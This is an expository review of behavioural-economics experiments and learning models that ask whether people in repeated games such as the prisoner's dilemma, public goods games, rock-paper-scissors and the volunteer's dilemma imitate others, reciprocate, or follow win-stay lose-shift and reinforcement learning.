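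Experiments with larger groups can help distinguish learning from one's own payoffs from copying those who do better. Suppose a player cooperates with four neighbours and earns 30 cents from each of the three who also cooperate. The fourth defects and earns €1.30 in total from games with its own neighbours. A player who learns from their own payoffs and is content with 60 cents keeps cooperating after earning 90 cents, while a player who copies the most successful neighbour defects. Experimenters can also control what players see, since players can't deliberately copy success they can't observe.

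### Switching among neighbours whose payoffs are visible

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, had 400 biology students play this kind of game in groups of 16. Each group occupied a virtual 4 × 4 grid with opposite edges joined, so every student had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, students chose one move to play against all four. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 40, 30, 10 and 0 cents. After every round, students saw their neighbours' moves and total earnings.

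In the 15 groups with fixed neighbours, students made 5,760 decisions to keep or change their move. At the start, 62 percent of choices fitted the rule "imitate the best", which means adopting the move of whoever earned most, oneself included. The share that didn't fit fell by about 4 percent a round, from 38 percent to about 16 percent by the end.

At the start, 62 percent of students' choices matched their best neighbour's move. This overstates how much they copied, because someone who chooses between two moves at random will match half the time. In Traulsen and colleagues' model, 76 percent of choices at the start must therefore be random to produce the 38 percent that didn't match, which leaves only 24 percent for imitation. By the end, the random share is about 31 percent. Zheng and colleagues attribute about 62 percent of choices to imitation, but that is the starting figure and includes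 chance matches.

Students often switched even when they had nobody to copy. Defectors surrounded by four defectors switched to cooperation in 25 percent of 1,400 cases, and cooperators surrounded by four cooperators switched to defection in 28 percent of 45 cases. Traulsen and colleagues compare these switches to mutations and point out that they are far more frequent than most evolutionary models assume. The switches are random only in the sense that imitation can't explain them. A cooperator among cooperators may have defected deliberately, to earn €1.60 instead of €1.20.

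Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) doesn't explain these switches either, because players using it always switch after mutual defection and never after mutual cooperation. The students switched about equally often after both, although the estimate for cooperators is rough because it is based on only 45 cases.

So much switching also prevents cooperators from forming the lasting clusters that protect them in many models of imitation on a grid. In ten other groups, students got new neighbours every round. Cooperation started at about 70 percent in both kinds of group and then declined similarly.

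### How much apparent copying is chance

Defectors usually earn more than the cooperators around them, so almost anyone who defects appears to be copying their best-earning neighbour. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) tested for this effect with 169 people in Madrid, each of whom had eight neighbours on a grid. More than 70 percent of moves matched the best-earning neighbour's. The researchers then moved the players to random positions on the grid a thousand times, keeping each person's sequence of moves unchanged. Matches were about as frequent as in the real data, even though the players could not have been responding to these new neighbours. In questionnaires after the experiment, no participant claimed to have imitated the best-earning neighbour.

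Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) applied the same test to Traulsen and colleagues' data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. About 75 percent of moves matched the best neighbour's, a small but statistically significant increase over the shuffled data. In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner’s Dilemma experiments*, Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues later combined those data with the Madrid experiment and one with 625 people in Zaragoza. They looked at how often each player matched the best neighbour and found no significant evidence of imitation in any of the three experiments. The two analyses disagree about whether Traulsen and colleagues' students copied at all, but both suggest that they copied little if they did.

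The students in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment were more likely to switch moves the more a neighbour with the opposite move had out-earned them. This is further evidence for copying, but learning from one's own payoffs could produce the same pattern, because people whose neighbours earn much more have often done badly themselves. For example, a cooperator with four defecting neighbours earns nothing, while each of those neighbours earns at least 70 cents. The cooperator would be likely to switch even if they looked only at their own payoff.

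### Hiding other people's payoffs

In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) separated the two explanations by hiding neighbours' payoffs from some players. Participants played 50 rounds on the same kind of grid, with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0 points. Eighty people saw their neighbours' moves and payoffs, and another 64 saw only the moves. In both conditions, cooperation fell from about 50 percent to about 30 percent within roughly ten rounds.

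The average cooperation rates hid a difference in how people responded to payoff gaps. The next table shows the chance of switching moves, calculated from Grujić and Lenaerts's regression.

| Neighbours' lead in points | Payoffs hidden | Payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 36% | 44% |
| 20 | 42% | 60% |

People switched more often when their neighbours had earned more than they had, even if they couldn't see those earnings. This is most simply explained by their own low payoffs, although they could also work out part of the difference, since a cooperator knows that any defecting neighbour earned at least 9 points. When payoffs were visible, people responded more than twice as strongly to the difference, and this extra response is better evidence of copying than the switching alone.

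The evidence is still not conclusive. Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that seeing a large gap in payoffs may simply provoke a stronger emotional reaction. They also treated each person's 50 decisions as independent when they are related, so their significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

In an earlier experiment, Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel found no effect of payoff information. They compared people who saw each neighbour's payoff with people who saw the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors nearby. Both groups could tell which move had earned more, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when people lack that information.

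### Moody conditional cooperation

The Madrid researchers found a pattern that fitted their data better than imitation. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate whatever their neighbours had done, and if anything became slightly less likely to cooperate as more neighbours did. The researchers called this moody conditional cooperation, where a player's "mood" is their own last move.

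Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, describe the pattern with three numbers. If a share x of the neighbours cooperated in the last round, the player's chance of cooperating is:

- r + p·x after cooperating
- q after defecting.

Suppose r is 0.4, p is 0.3 and q is 0.2. A player who has just cooperated does so again with probability 0.4 if no neighbours cooperated and 0.7 if all of them did. A player who has just defected cooperates with probability 0.2 in either case. With a single neighbour, this is the memory-one strategy (0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2). Unlike a WSLS player, someone using it rarely returns to cooperation after mutual defection. They also cooperate less often after DC than after CD, whereas a semi-grim player would cooperate about equally often after both.

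People's choices in Grujić and Lenaerts's experiment depended far more on their own last move than on their neighbours' moves. According to another of their regressions, having cooperated in the last round raised a person's chance of cooperating by about 35 percentage points, while each cooperating neighbour raised it by less than 3.

In the first part of the Madrid experiment, the researchers classified 125 of the 169 participants as moody conditional cooperators and 41 as defectors, who always or mostly defected. By the third part, when participants had more experience, 91 were classified as moody conditional cooperators and 69 as defectors.

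In the middle part of the Madrid experiment, participants got new neighbours every round and largely stopped responding to others' cooperation. That makes sense if people cooperate in the hope that the same neighbours will reciprocate. But the students in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment showed much the same moody pattern with fixed and changing neighbours. The results may differ because the Madrid participants had already played a long game with fixed neighbours, while the students with changing neighbours had not.

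### Which updating rules keep the pattern stable

Moody conditional cooperation describes what people do without explaining why they keep doing it. Cimini and Sánchez simulated 1,000 players, each with its own values of q, p and r, and let the players change these values by one of seven rules. In four of the rules, players took payoffs into account when copying a neighbour's values. In the fifth, they copied a neighbour at random. In the sixth, they moved towards the best reply to their neighbours' last moves. The seventh was Bush-Mosteller reinforcement learning.

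Copying usually left a single set of values in the whole population. The surviving set varied between simulations, and cooperation depended heavily on how the network connected the players. Players who moved towards the best reply always ended up defecting. Neither result resembles the experiments, where different kinds of player coexist and fixed networks make little difference to cooperation.

Reinforcement learners with an aspiration level between P and R did much better. They cooperated in about 30 percent of their moves on every kind of network, and q, p and r settled near values that fitted human data, whatever their starting values. When 20 percent of the players always defected, cooperation dropped to 25 percent, but the other players' q, p and r stayed the same because each player learned only from its own payoffs and did not compare itself with the defectors. Cimini and Sánchez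 also let aspirations adjust to experience. The average aspiration stayed between P and R, and cooperation settled at about 20 percent.

These simulations show that reinforcement learning can maintain moody conditional cooperation, but they don't show that learning can produce it. Ezaki and colleagues object that Cimini and Sánchez built the pattern into their players, who could adjust q, p and r but always had separate rules for the two moods.

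Ezaki and colleagues' own players have no such rules. They are Bush-Mosteller learners who don't know what their neighbours did. The moody pattern still appears, because cooperating neighbours raise a player's payoff. The next table shows how this works for a player with four neighbours, Axelrod's payoffs, an aspiration level of 0.5 and an initial 0.5 chance of cooperating. The sensitivity to payoffs is 0.4, one of the values the researchers used.

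| Cooperating neighbours | Average payoff from cooperating | New chance of cooperating | Average payoff from defecting | New chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.03 |

After cooperating, the player becomes more cooperative if at least one neighbour cooperated, and the effect grows with each additional cooperator. After defecting, the player is satisfied whatever the neighbours did, and so becomes less cooperative, especially when many neighbours cooperated. To an observer, the player would seem to reciprocate cooperation only when in a cooperative mood, that is, after having just cooperated.

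In the simulations, the downward slope after defection is gentler than in the table, partly because players make the wrong move 20 percent of the time. Players who have just defected also tend to have been unlikely to cooperate in the first place, so their chance of cooperating has less room to fall.

The pattern depends on the aspiration level. Ezaki and colleagues obtained it with aspiration levels between the payoffs S and P, where players resemble noisy users of grim trigger. At a level of 2, where the fixed rule would be WSLS, the pattern disappeared. Players without cooperating neighbours became more likely to cooperate after defecting than after cooperating, the opposite of what people do. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, found that Bush-Mosteller learning also approximately explains when fixed networks raise human cooperation, given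 the benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours.

Cimini and Sánchez's learners needed an aspiration level between the payoffs for mutual defection (P) and mutual cooperation (R), while Ezaki and colleagues' learners needed a lower one. Both models use reinforcement learning, but they differ on how high a payoff must be to satisfy people.

### Testing the learning models on people

An experiment with 200 students at Hokkaido University tested these ideas. Groups of four played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 rounds of a public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator paid 5 yen for each of the other three members to receive 10. Half the students kept the same partners throughout each game, and half changed partners every round. All saw the moves and earnings of the people they had just played with or were about to play with.

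In fixed groups, people cooperated more when more of the others had cooperated, and this response was equally strong whether or not they had cooperated themselves in the last round. They were also more likely to cooperate overall if they had just cooperated. This moodiness differs from the kind found in Madrid. In the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, people didn't respond to others' cooperation.

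The researchers fitted four models to the students' choices: conditional cooperation, moody conditional cooperation, Bush-Mosteller learning and a Roth-Erev-type learning model. The two learning models fitted about as well as moody conditional cooperation. After a penalty for extra parameters, a learning model ranked first in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma and in the public goods game with changing partners, while moody conditional cooperation ranked first in the public goods game with fixed partners.

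These results are consistent with Ezaki and colleagues' explanation, but the fitted learning model is not WSLS because it has no lose-shift. The estimated aspiration level was below the lowest possible payoff, so players counted every result as a win and differed only in how strongly each payoff reinforced their last move. This estimate also differs from the aspiration levels required in the simulations.

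The comparison also couldn't show whether students copied successful group members, because none of the four models included copying. The students had all the information they needed to copy them.

### Why contributions fall in public goods games

In a public goods game, each person decides how much of a sum of money to put into a common pool. In the Hokkaido version, the experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four members. A person who contributed 10 yen got back 4, and each of the other three also gained 4. Each person therefore earns the most by keeping everything, although the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything. In most such experiments, people contribute a good deal at first and less as the rounds go by.

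One explanation is that many people care about others but want to see them do their share. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 61 percent of participants said they would contribute more if others did, and 19 percent would contribute nothing. If these conditional cooperators give slightly less than they expect from others, contributions fall over time. For example, if each member of a group gives 80 percent of the previous round's average, the average contribution falls from 10 units to about 3 in five rounds.

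The rival explanation is that people misunderstand the game at first and gradually discover that contributing costs them money. If someone raises their contribution by 5 units and earns 3 fewer as a result, they take this as a reason to contribute less. But if the other three together contribute 10 units more in the same round, the person's payoff rises by 1 and contributing looks profitable. People who learn this way would reduce their contributions slowly, even if they cared only about money from the start.

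Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Heinrich Nax and Stuart West compared these explanations in 2015, using games that gave people different amounts of information. Some participants didn't know they were in a group and thought they were putting money into a "black box" that returned some amount. Others had the usual information about contributions, and a third set also saw what their group members earned. Learning to increase one's own income explained individual behaviour best. Conditional cooperation appeared with the usual information but disappeared when people could more clearly see the consequences of contributing.

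The black-box games give the clearest evidence for learning from one's own payoffs, because nobody can copy or reciprocate in them. The games in which people saw others' earnings are harder to interpret, because whoever contributes least in a group always earns most. People might contribute less because they now understand the game or because they copy the top earner.

Supporters of social preferences have replied that misunderstanding can't account for everything. Burton-Chellew and West, with Claire El Mouden, reported in 2016 that people fell into the same types, including conditional cooperators, when they played with computers, which have no welfare to care about. In 2024 Guangrong Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison after giving participants more training, and found that they contributed more when playing with people than with computers, as expected if they care about others.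 Hausladen and colleagues say the widely accepted view is that both confusion and social preferences play a part, though the dispute continues.

The Hokkaido results also suggest that confusion doesn't fully explain people's contributions. People contributed more in fixed groups than in changing ones, although the payoffs were equally easy to misunderstand in both. The researchers also tested a rule by which people keep moving their contribution in whichever direction has recently paid, and it fitted the data worse than all four main models. Burton-Chellew and colleagues had found support for a rule of this kind. They used regressions to test whether it helped explain changes in contributions, whereas the Hokkaido researchers compared how well complete models fitted the data.

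### Inferring what players are trying to do

Most of these studies start with an assumption about what counts as a good result and examine how people respond to it. Hausladen and colleagues instead treat players as imperfect Q-learners and infer the rewards that would make their observed choices most likely, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In their model, players can switch from one round to the next between two aims, one that favours contributing and one that favours keeping the money.

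Hausladen and colleagues pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people and grouped contribution histories with similar shapes, even when the same change happened in different rounds. In ten-round games, they found six groups, including persistent free riders, steady contributors, and people who contributed nearly everything until they suddenly stopped for good. They compare this last group to players using grim trigger or WSLS. Grim trigger is the better match, because a WSLS player dissatisfied with universal free riding would start contributing again.

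Another group, the "Switchers", had close to an even chance of changing aims in every round and responded only weakly to what others contributed. They made up 21 percent of participants overall, but their share fell as games got longer, from 41 percent in seven-round games to 34 percent in ten-round games, 10 percent in 20-round games and zero in 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people experiment at first and settle down if they have time. But the data came from different experiments, so something other than length may explain the trend.

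People who chose at random would also have an even chance of changing direction, and many of Traulsen and colleagues' students seemed to choose that way. Hausladen and colleagues interpret the switching as active experimentation and advise patience with it, since a Switcher who stops contributing will often start again. The groups are also fairly loose, as 27 percent of participants in the ten-round games resembled another group more closely than their own.

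Participants in these games saw the average contribution of the other members but not what each member earned, so they could reciprocate and learn from their own payoffs but couldn't identify and copy the most successful member. A game that showed individual earnings might produce a different set of types.

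## Rock-paper-scissors and other games where the rule has been tested

Someone who keeps contributing to a public good after a high payoff may be repeating a choice that worked or returning other people's generosity. The usual laboratory version of rock-paper-scissors rules out the second explanation because one player's gain is always the other's loss, so there is no cooperation to reward.

At the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move a third of the time, whatever happened in the last round, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. Players therefore stay with their last move one third of the time and shift two thirds of the time, after wins and losses alike. These rates are an exact benchmark for detecting win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), under which staying or shifting depends on the last result.

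### Cycles in groups of six

In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014), 360 students played 300 rounds in groups of six, with new random pairs every round. A loss paid 0, a draw paid 1, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. On average the students chose rock 36 percent of the time, paper 33 percent and scissors 32 percent, which is close to equilibrium.

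However, their successive choices were not independent. Winners were considerably more likely to repeat their move than to switch to either of the others. When a win paid at least 2, losers most often switched to the move that would have beaten their opponent's last one.

These habits produced a slow cycle in the group. The most common move tended to change from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, which took 32 to 56 rounds on average, depending on the payoffs. When rock is common, paper players win often and tend to keep their move, while scissors players lose often and tend to switch. Paper therefore gains on scissors, even if players who switch have no preference between the other two moves.

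Wang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of students' different responses to wins, draws and losses, and a model using these probabilities produced cycles at about the observed speed. A model in which players responded only to their own last move produced almost no cycling. The cycle among the students was still weak, and 11 of the 59 groups analysed drifted in the opposite direction.

Only the groups in which a win paid 2 played a game of pure conflict, because each pair's points then always added up to 2. If a win pays 9, a pair gets 9 points when someone wins and only 2 when they draw, so both players can gain by avoiding draws. *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Zhou, 2016) describes one way to do this, in which one player chooses randomly between rock and scissors while the other always plays paper. They never draw, and each averages 4.5 points a round, compared with 3.33 in equilibrium.

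Wang and colleagues also calculated how much a group could earn if all its members used the same rule for responding to results. When a win paid a lot, groups using the best rules earned about 10 percent more than with equilibrium play. One of these rules resembled WSLS, but others did about as well, including one in which players almost always switched, usually in the same direction. The students' responses differed considerably from WSLS. Their responses were broadly similar across payoffs, so the chance to gain by avoiding draws probably doesn't explain them.

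### Staying after wins and shifting after losses

Zhou expected weaker habits when the same two players stay together, because each can then learn to exploit the other's patterns. In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, the psychologist Benjamin Dyson and colleagues had 31 students play 225 rounds against a single computer opponent that chose each move equally often in a random order. The students tended to switch moves after losses and draws, but after wins they didn't repeat their move significantly more often than they switched to either of the other two.

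After a draw, players favoured the move that beats the one both had just played. After a loss, they leaned slightly towards the move that would have beaten the computer's. Staying after a win fits the same pattern, because the winning move would beat the opponent's last move again. Someone who expects an opponent to repeat its last move, and plays to beat it, will therefore look like a WSLS player even if they ignore their own payoffs.

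*Variability in competitive decision-making speed and quality against exploiting and exploitative opponents* reports three more experiments, each with 36 people who played 270 rounds. The computer played randomly in the first. In the second, it was programmed to exploit any move the player had favoured in the last six rounds. In the third, it played one move in 51 percent of rounds. The table shows how people responded.

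| Computer opponent | Stayed after a win | Shifted after a loss | Shifted after a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.7% | 77.2% | 70.7% |
| Exploits the player's favourite | 30.2% | 80.2% | 73.7% |
| Has a favourite move | 43.9% | 73.9% | 66.1% |
| Equilibrium benchmark | 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

People shifted after losses significantly more often than the benchmark in all three experiments, but stayed after wins significantly more often only in the third. Against the random computer, losers chose each of the other two moves about equally often, so they showed no sign of copying the winner.

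Dyson concludes that people have more control over staying after a win than over shifting after a loss, which is more like a reflex. He cites earlier work in which changing the value of a win affected how often people stayed, but changing the value of a loss didn't affect how often they shifted. In rats, damage to part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, removed the tendency to shift after a loss but not to stay after a win. If the two tendencies have separate causes, researchers should measure them separately.

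The human experiments give weaker evidence that shifting is a reflex. Against a computer that plays rock most often, the best plan is to play paper every time, even after a loss. People who learned this should have shifted less after losses. But participants won only 35 percent of rounds, while always choosing the best move would have won 51 percent. They may have kept shifting because they hadn't noticed which move the computer played most often.

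People also responded faster after losses than after wins (457 versus 543 milliseconds against the random computer). Dyson argues that haste leads to worse decisions. But slowing the game by making people insert a credit before each round didn't reduce shifting after losses against the random computer.

### Learning to break the rule

People can learn to do the opposite of WSLS when doing so wins more often. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, had two groups of 40 people play some blocks of rounds against a random computer and other blocks against a predictable one. The predictable computer followed a rule in 70 percent of rounds and chose randomly in the rest, so a player who knew the rule could win about 80 percent of the time.

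For the first group, the computer usually switched to the move that its previous move beats, for example from rock to scissors. The best reply was to switch after a win or a loss and to stay after a draw. For the second group, the computer switched in the other direction, so the best reply was to switch after a win and stay after a loss, the reverse of WSLS. The first group won 49 percent of rounds and the second 47 percent, well above the one third expected by chance. However, fewer than half the people in each group beat chance in both of their blocks against the predictable computer.

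Across the two groups, people chose the best reply 60 percent of the time after wins, 50 percent after draws and 43 percent after losses. Whether the best reply agreed with WSLS made no detectable difference. Losses seem to have interfered with learning, since people chose worse after losses than after draws even though they lost about as often as they drew and so had about as much practice after each.

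Against the random computer, both groups on average stayed and shifted at about the benchmark rates, but individuals differed. In one block of the first experiment, six people stayed unusually often after wins, 13 favoured a particular switch, and 21 showed no clear tendency. Sundvall and Dyson suggest that people played more randomly than in earlier experiments because they also faced a predictable opponent, but they haven't tested this.

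In *Deliberately making miskates* (Zhang, Huynh and Dyson, 2023), people played matching pennies, a game with two moves and no draws, and tried either to win or to lose as many rounds as possible. The computer opponent repeated the same move in some stretches and alternated in others, mixed with random play. The table gives the results of the first two experiments.

| Player's aim | Computer's pattern | Stayed after a win | Shifted after a loss |
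|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Repeats | 80% | 56% |
| Win | Alternates | 37% | 38% |
| Lose | Repeats | 45% | 23% |
| Lose | Alternates | 57% | 61% |

When people wanted to win, the computer's pattern changed how often they stayed after a win by 43 percentage points and how often they shifted after a loss by 18. When they wanted to lose, it changed staying after a win by 12 points and shifting after a loss by 38. People adapted more after the result they wanted, so shifting after a loss is not always the less flexible response.

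Zhang and colleagues conclude that win-stay, lose-shift has no privileged status. They also found that people carried it out no faster than the opposite responses. Practice may explain part of the pattern, because people who tried to win had more wins to learn from, and people who tried to lose had more losses.

Success can also affect behaviour for longer than one round. Dyson and Asad (2021), in *A micro-genesis account of longer-form reinforcement learning in structured and unstructured environments*, combined ten rock-paper-scissors experiments and examined people's choices in the two rounds after each result. People were more likely to stay with the same move for both rounds after a win than after a loss or draw, but only if the computer had a favourite move. Those who did this more often also won more. Causation probably runs in both directions, since staying with the right move is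 how someone beats such an opponent.

### How many past results people use

Many psychologists have tested WSLS on people who choose without another player. Sundvall and Dyson cite experiments with a simulated slot machine in which people often followed the rule even when it lowered their winnings. Dyson and Asad cite studies in which fairly simple WSLS models accounted for people's choices better than more complex reinforcement learning models. Reinforcement learning models can also take earlier results into account, but whether that helps depends on the task and on how much of the past people use.

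Suppose people guess whether a ball will appear on the left or the right, and it appears on the left 70 percent of the time, at random. WSLS players always choose the side where the ball last appeared, so they choose left 70 percent of the time, which is called probability matching. They guess correctly 58 percent of the time. The next table shows what happens if players instead choose the side that was more common over a longer period.

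| Past results used | Chooses left | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (WSLS) | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| 11 | 92% | 67% |
| All, after a very long time | 100% | 70% |

Reinforcement learners can fall anywhere in this range. Suppose a learner keeps a value for each side and moves both values towards the latest result at a learning rate α. After the ball has appeared on the left for a long time, the value of left is close to 1 and the value of right is close to 0. If the ball then appears on the right, the values become 1 − α and α. The learner switches after this loss only if α is above 0.5. With α at 0.1, it switches only after seven losses in a row.

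A fast learner is therefore hard to tell apart from a WSLS player, but a slow learner behaves quite differently after one loss. Choices after a loss that ends a run of wins are the most useful for comparing the models. If the better option changes every few rounds, people have good reason to rely on the latest result, and a WSLS model may fit their choices well. If the odds stay the same for hundreds of rounds, people who take more past results into account will do better, and a slower learning model should fit their choices more closely. So a good fit in one task doesn't show which rule people use in another.

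The two kinds of model may also differ in how they handle wins and losses. A flexible WSLS model has separate probabilities of staying after a win and shifting after a loss, so it can represent people who stay after 37 percent of wins and shift after 77 percent of losses. A reinforcement learning model with one learning rate for both is less able to represent this pattern. A WSLS model could then fit better because people respond differently to wins and losses, even if they remember more than the last result.

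*Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* fitted a reinforcement learning model to the choices of 84 people in a task with the same 70 percent odds. The researchers estimated that 85 percent of people were looking for patterns and believed that each result depended on the previous one or two. Looking for patterns reduced performance by an estimated 6 percent, compared with 19 percent for exploring the less rewarding option and 13 percent for giving too much weight to recent results. People's average choices can thus resemble those of WSLS players for reasons other than reliance on the latest result.

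### Taking turns to volunteer

Turn-taking is a harder test for these models because it requires people to change their behaviour after a good result. In the volunteer's dilemma, the whole group benefits if at least one member pays a cost, but each member prefers that someone else pay it. Nunner, Przepiorka and Janssen (2022), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions*, tried to reproduce an experiment by Andreas Diekmann and Wojtek Przepiorka in which the same three people played 48 to 56 rounds.

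Each person received 80 points if anyone in the group volunteered, but a volunteer lost 50 points. When this loss was the same for everyone, group members tended to take turns volunteering, which gives each of them an average of 63 points a round. In another version, one member lost only 10 points by volunteering, and that person usually volunteered every round.

WSLS can explain the second result but not the first. Suppose everyone is satisfied with 50 points or more. In the unequal version, the member with the low cost earns 70 by volunteering and keeps doing it, while the others earn 30 if they volunteer, so they stop. From any starting point, the group settles on the low-cost volunteer within three rounds. With equal costs, a lone volunteer earns 30 and stops, while the other two earn 80 and still don't volunteer. Nobody volunteers in the next round, so all three earn nothing and switch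 to volunteering. Each then earns 30, and they all stop. The group alternates between these two outcomes and averages 15 points per person per round.

Nunner and colleagues compared three kinds of Q-learner. The classic kind remembered its own last two moves and decided each round whether to volunteer. The second chose a complete plan for the next three rounds. The third kind chose whether to volunteer immediately, wait until the second or third round, or just sit out the next round.

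For each kind, the researchers tried 968 combinations of settings. They compared how often the simulated groups and the human groups had one regular volunteer, two members taking turns, or three members taking turns. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for the best settings. The last column gives the error when both versions of the game must use the same settings.

| Kind of learner | Unequal costs | Equal costs | Both versions |
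|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every round | 3.9 | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Plans three rounds | 25.0 | 6.8 | 19.6 |
| Plans when to volunteer | 13.5 | 5.1 | 16.5 |

The classic learners reproduced the regular volunteer well but seldom took turns among all three members. Learners that chose plans reproduced turn-taking much better, just as players in models of the prisoner's dilemma cooperate more easily when they learn about whole strategies. But the researchers made turn-taking easier by offering plans up to three rounds long, the length a group of three needs. No model fitted both versions closely with the same settings. The researchers chose the best settings after seeing the human data, so the small errors in the first two columns don't show that the models could predict a new experiment.

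Models generally fitted better when learners gave less weight to future rewards. Nunner and colleagues also conclude that most models fitted better when learners aimed for high rewards for the whole group, but their detailed results cast doubt on this. All eight of their best-fitting versions used selfish learners, and the regression results in their appendix, if labelled correctly, favour selfish learners in five of six comparisons.

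Even the models that learned to take turns sometimes needed 100 rounds to settle into a stable pattern, about twice the length of the human game. The participants could see who had volunteered in each round, so they could recognise a sequence and work out whose turn came next. The simulated learners had to find the same sequence from the payoffs of the plans they tried.
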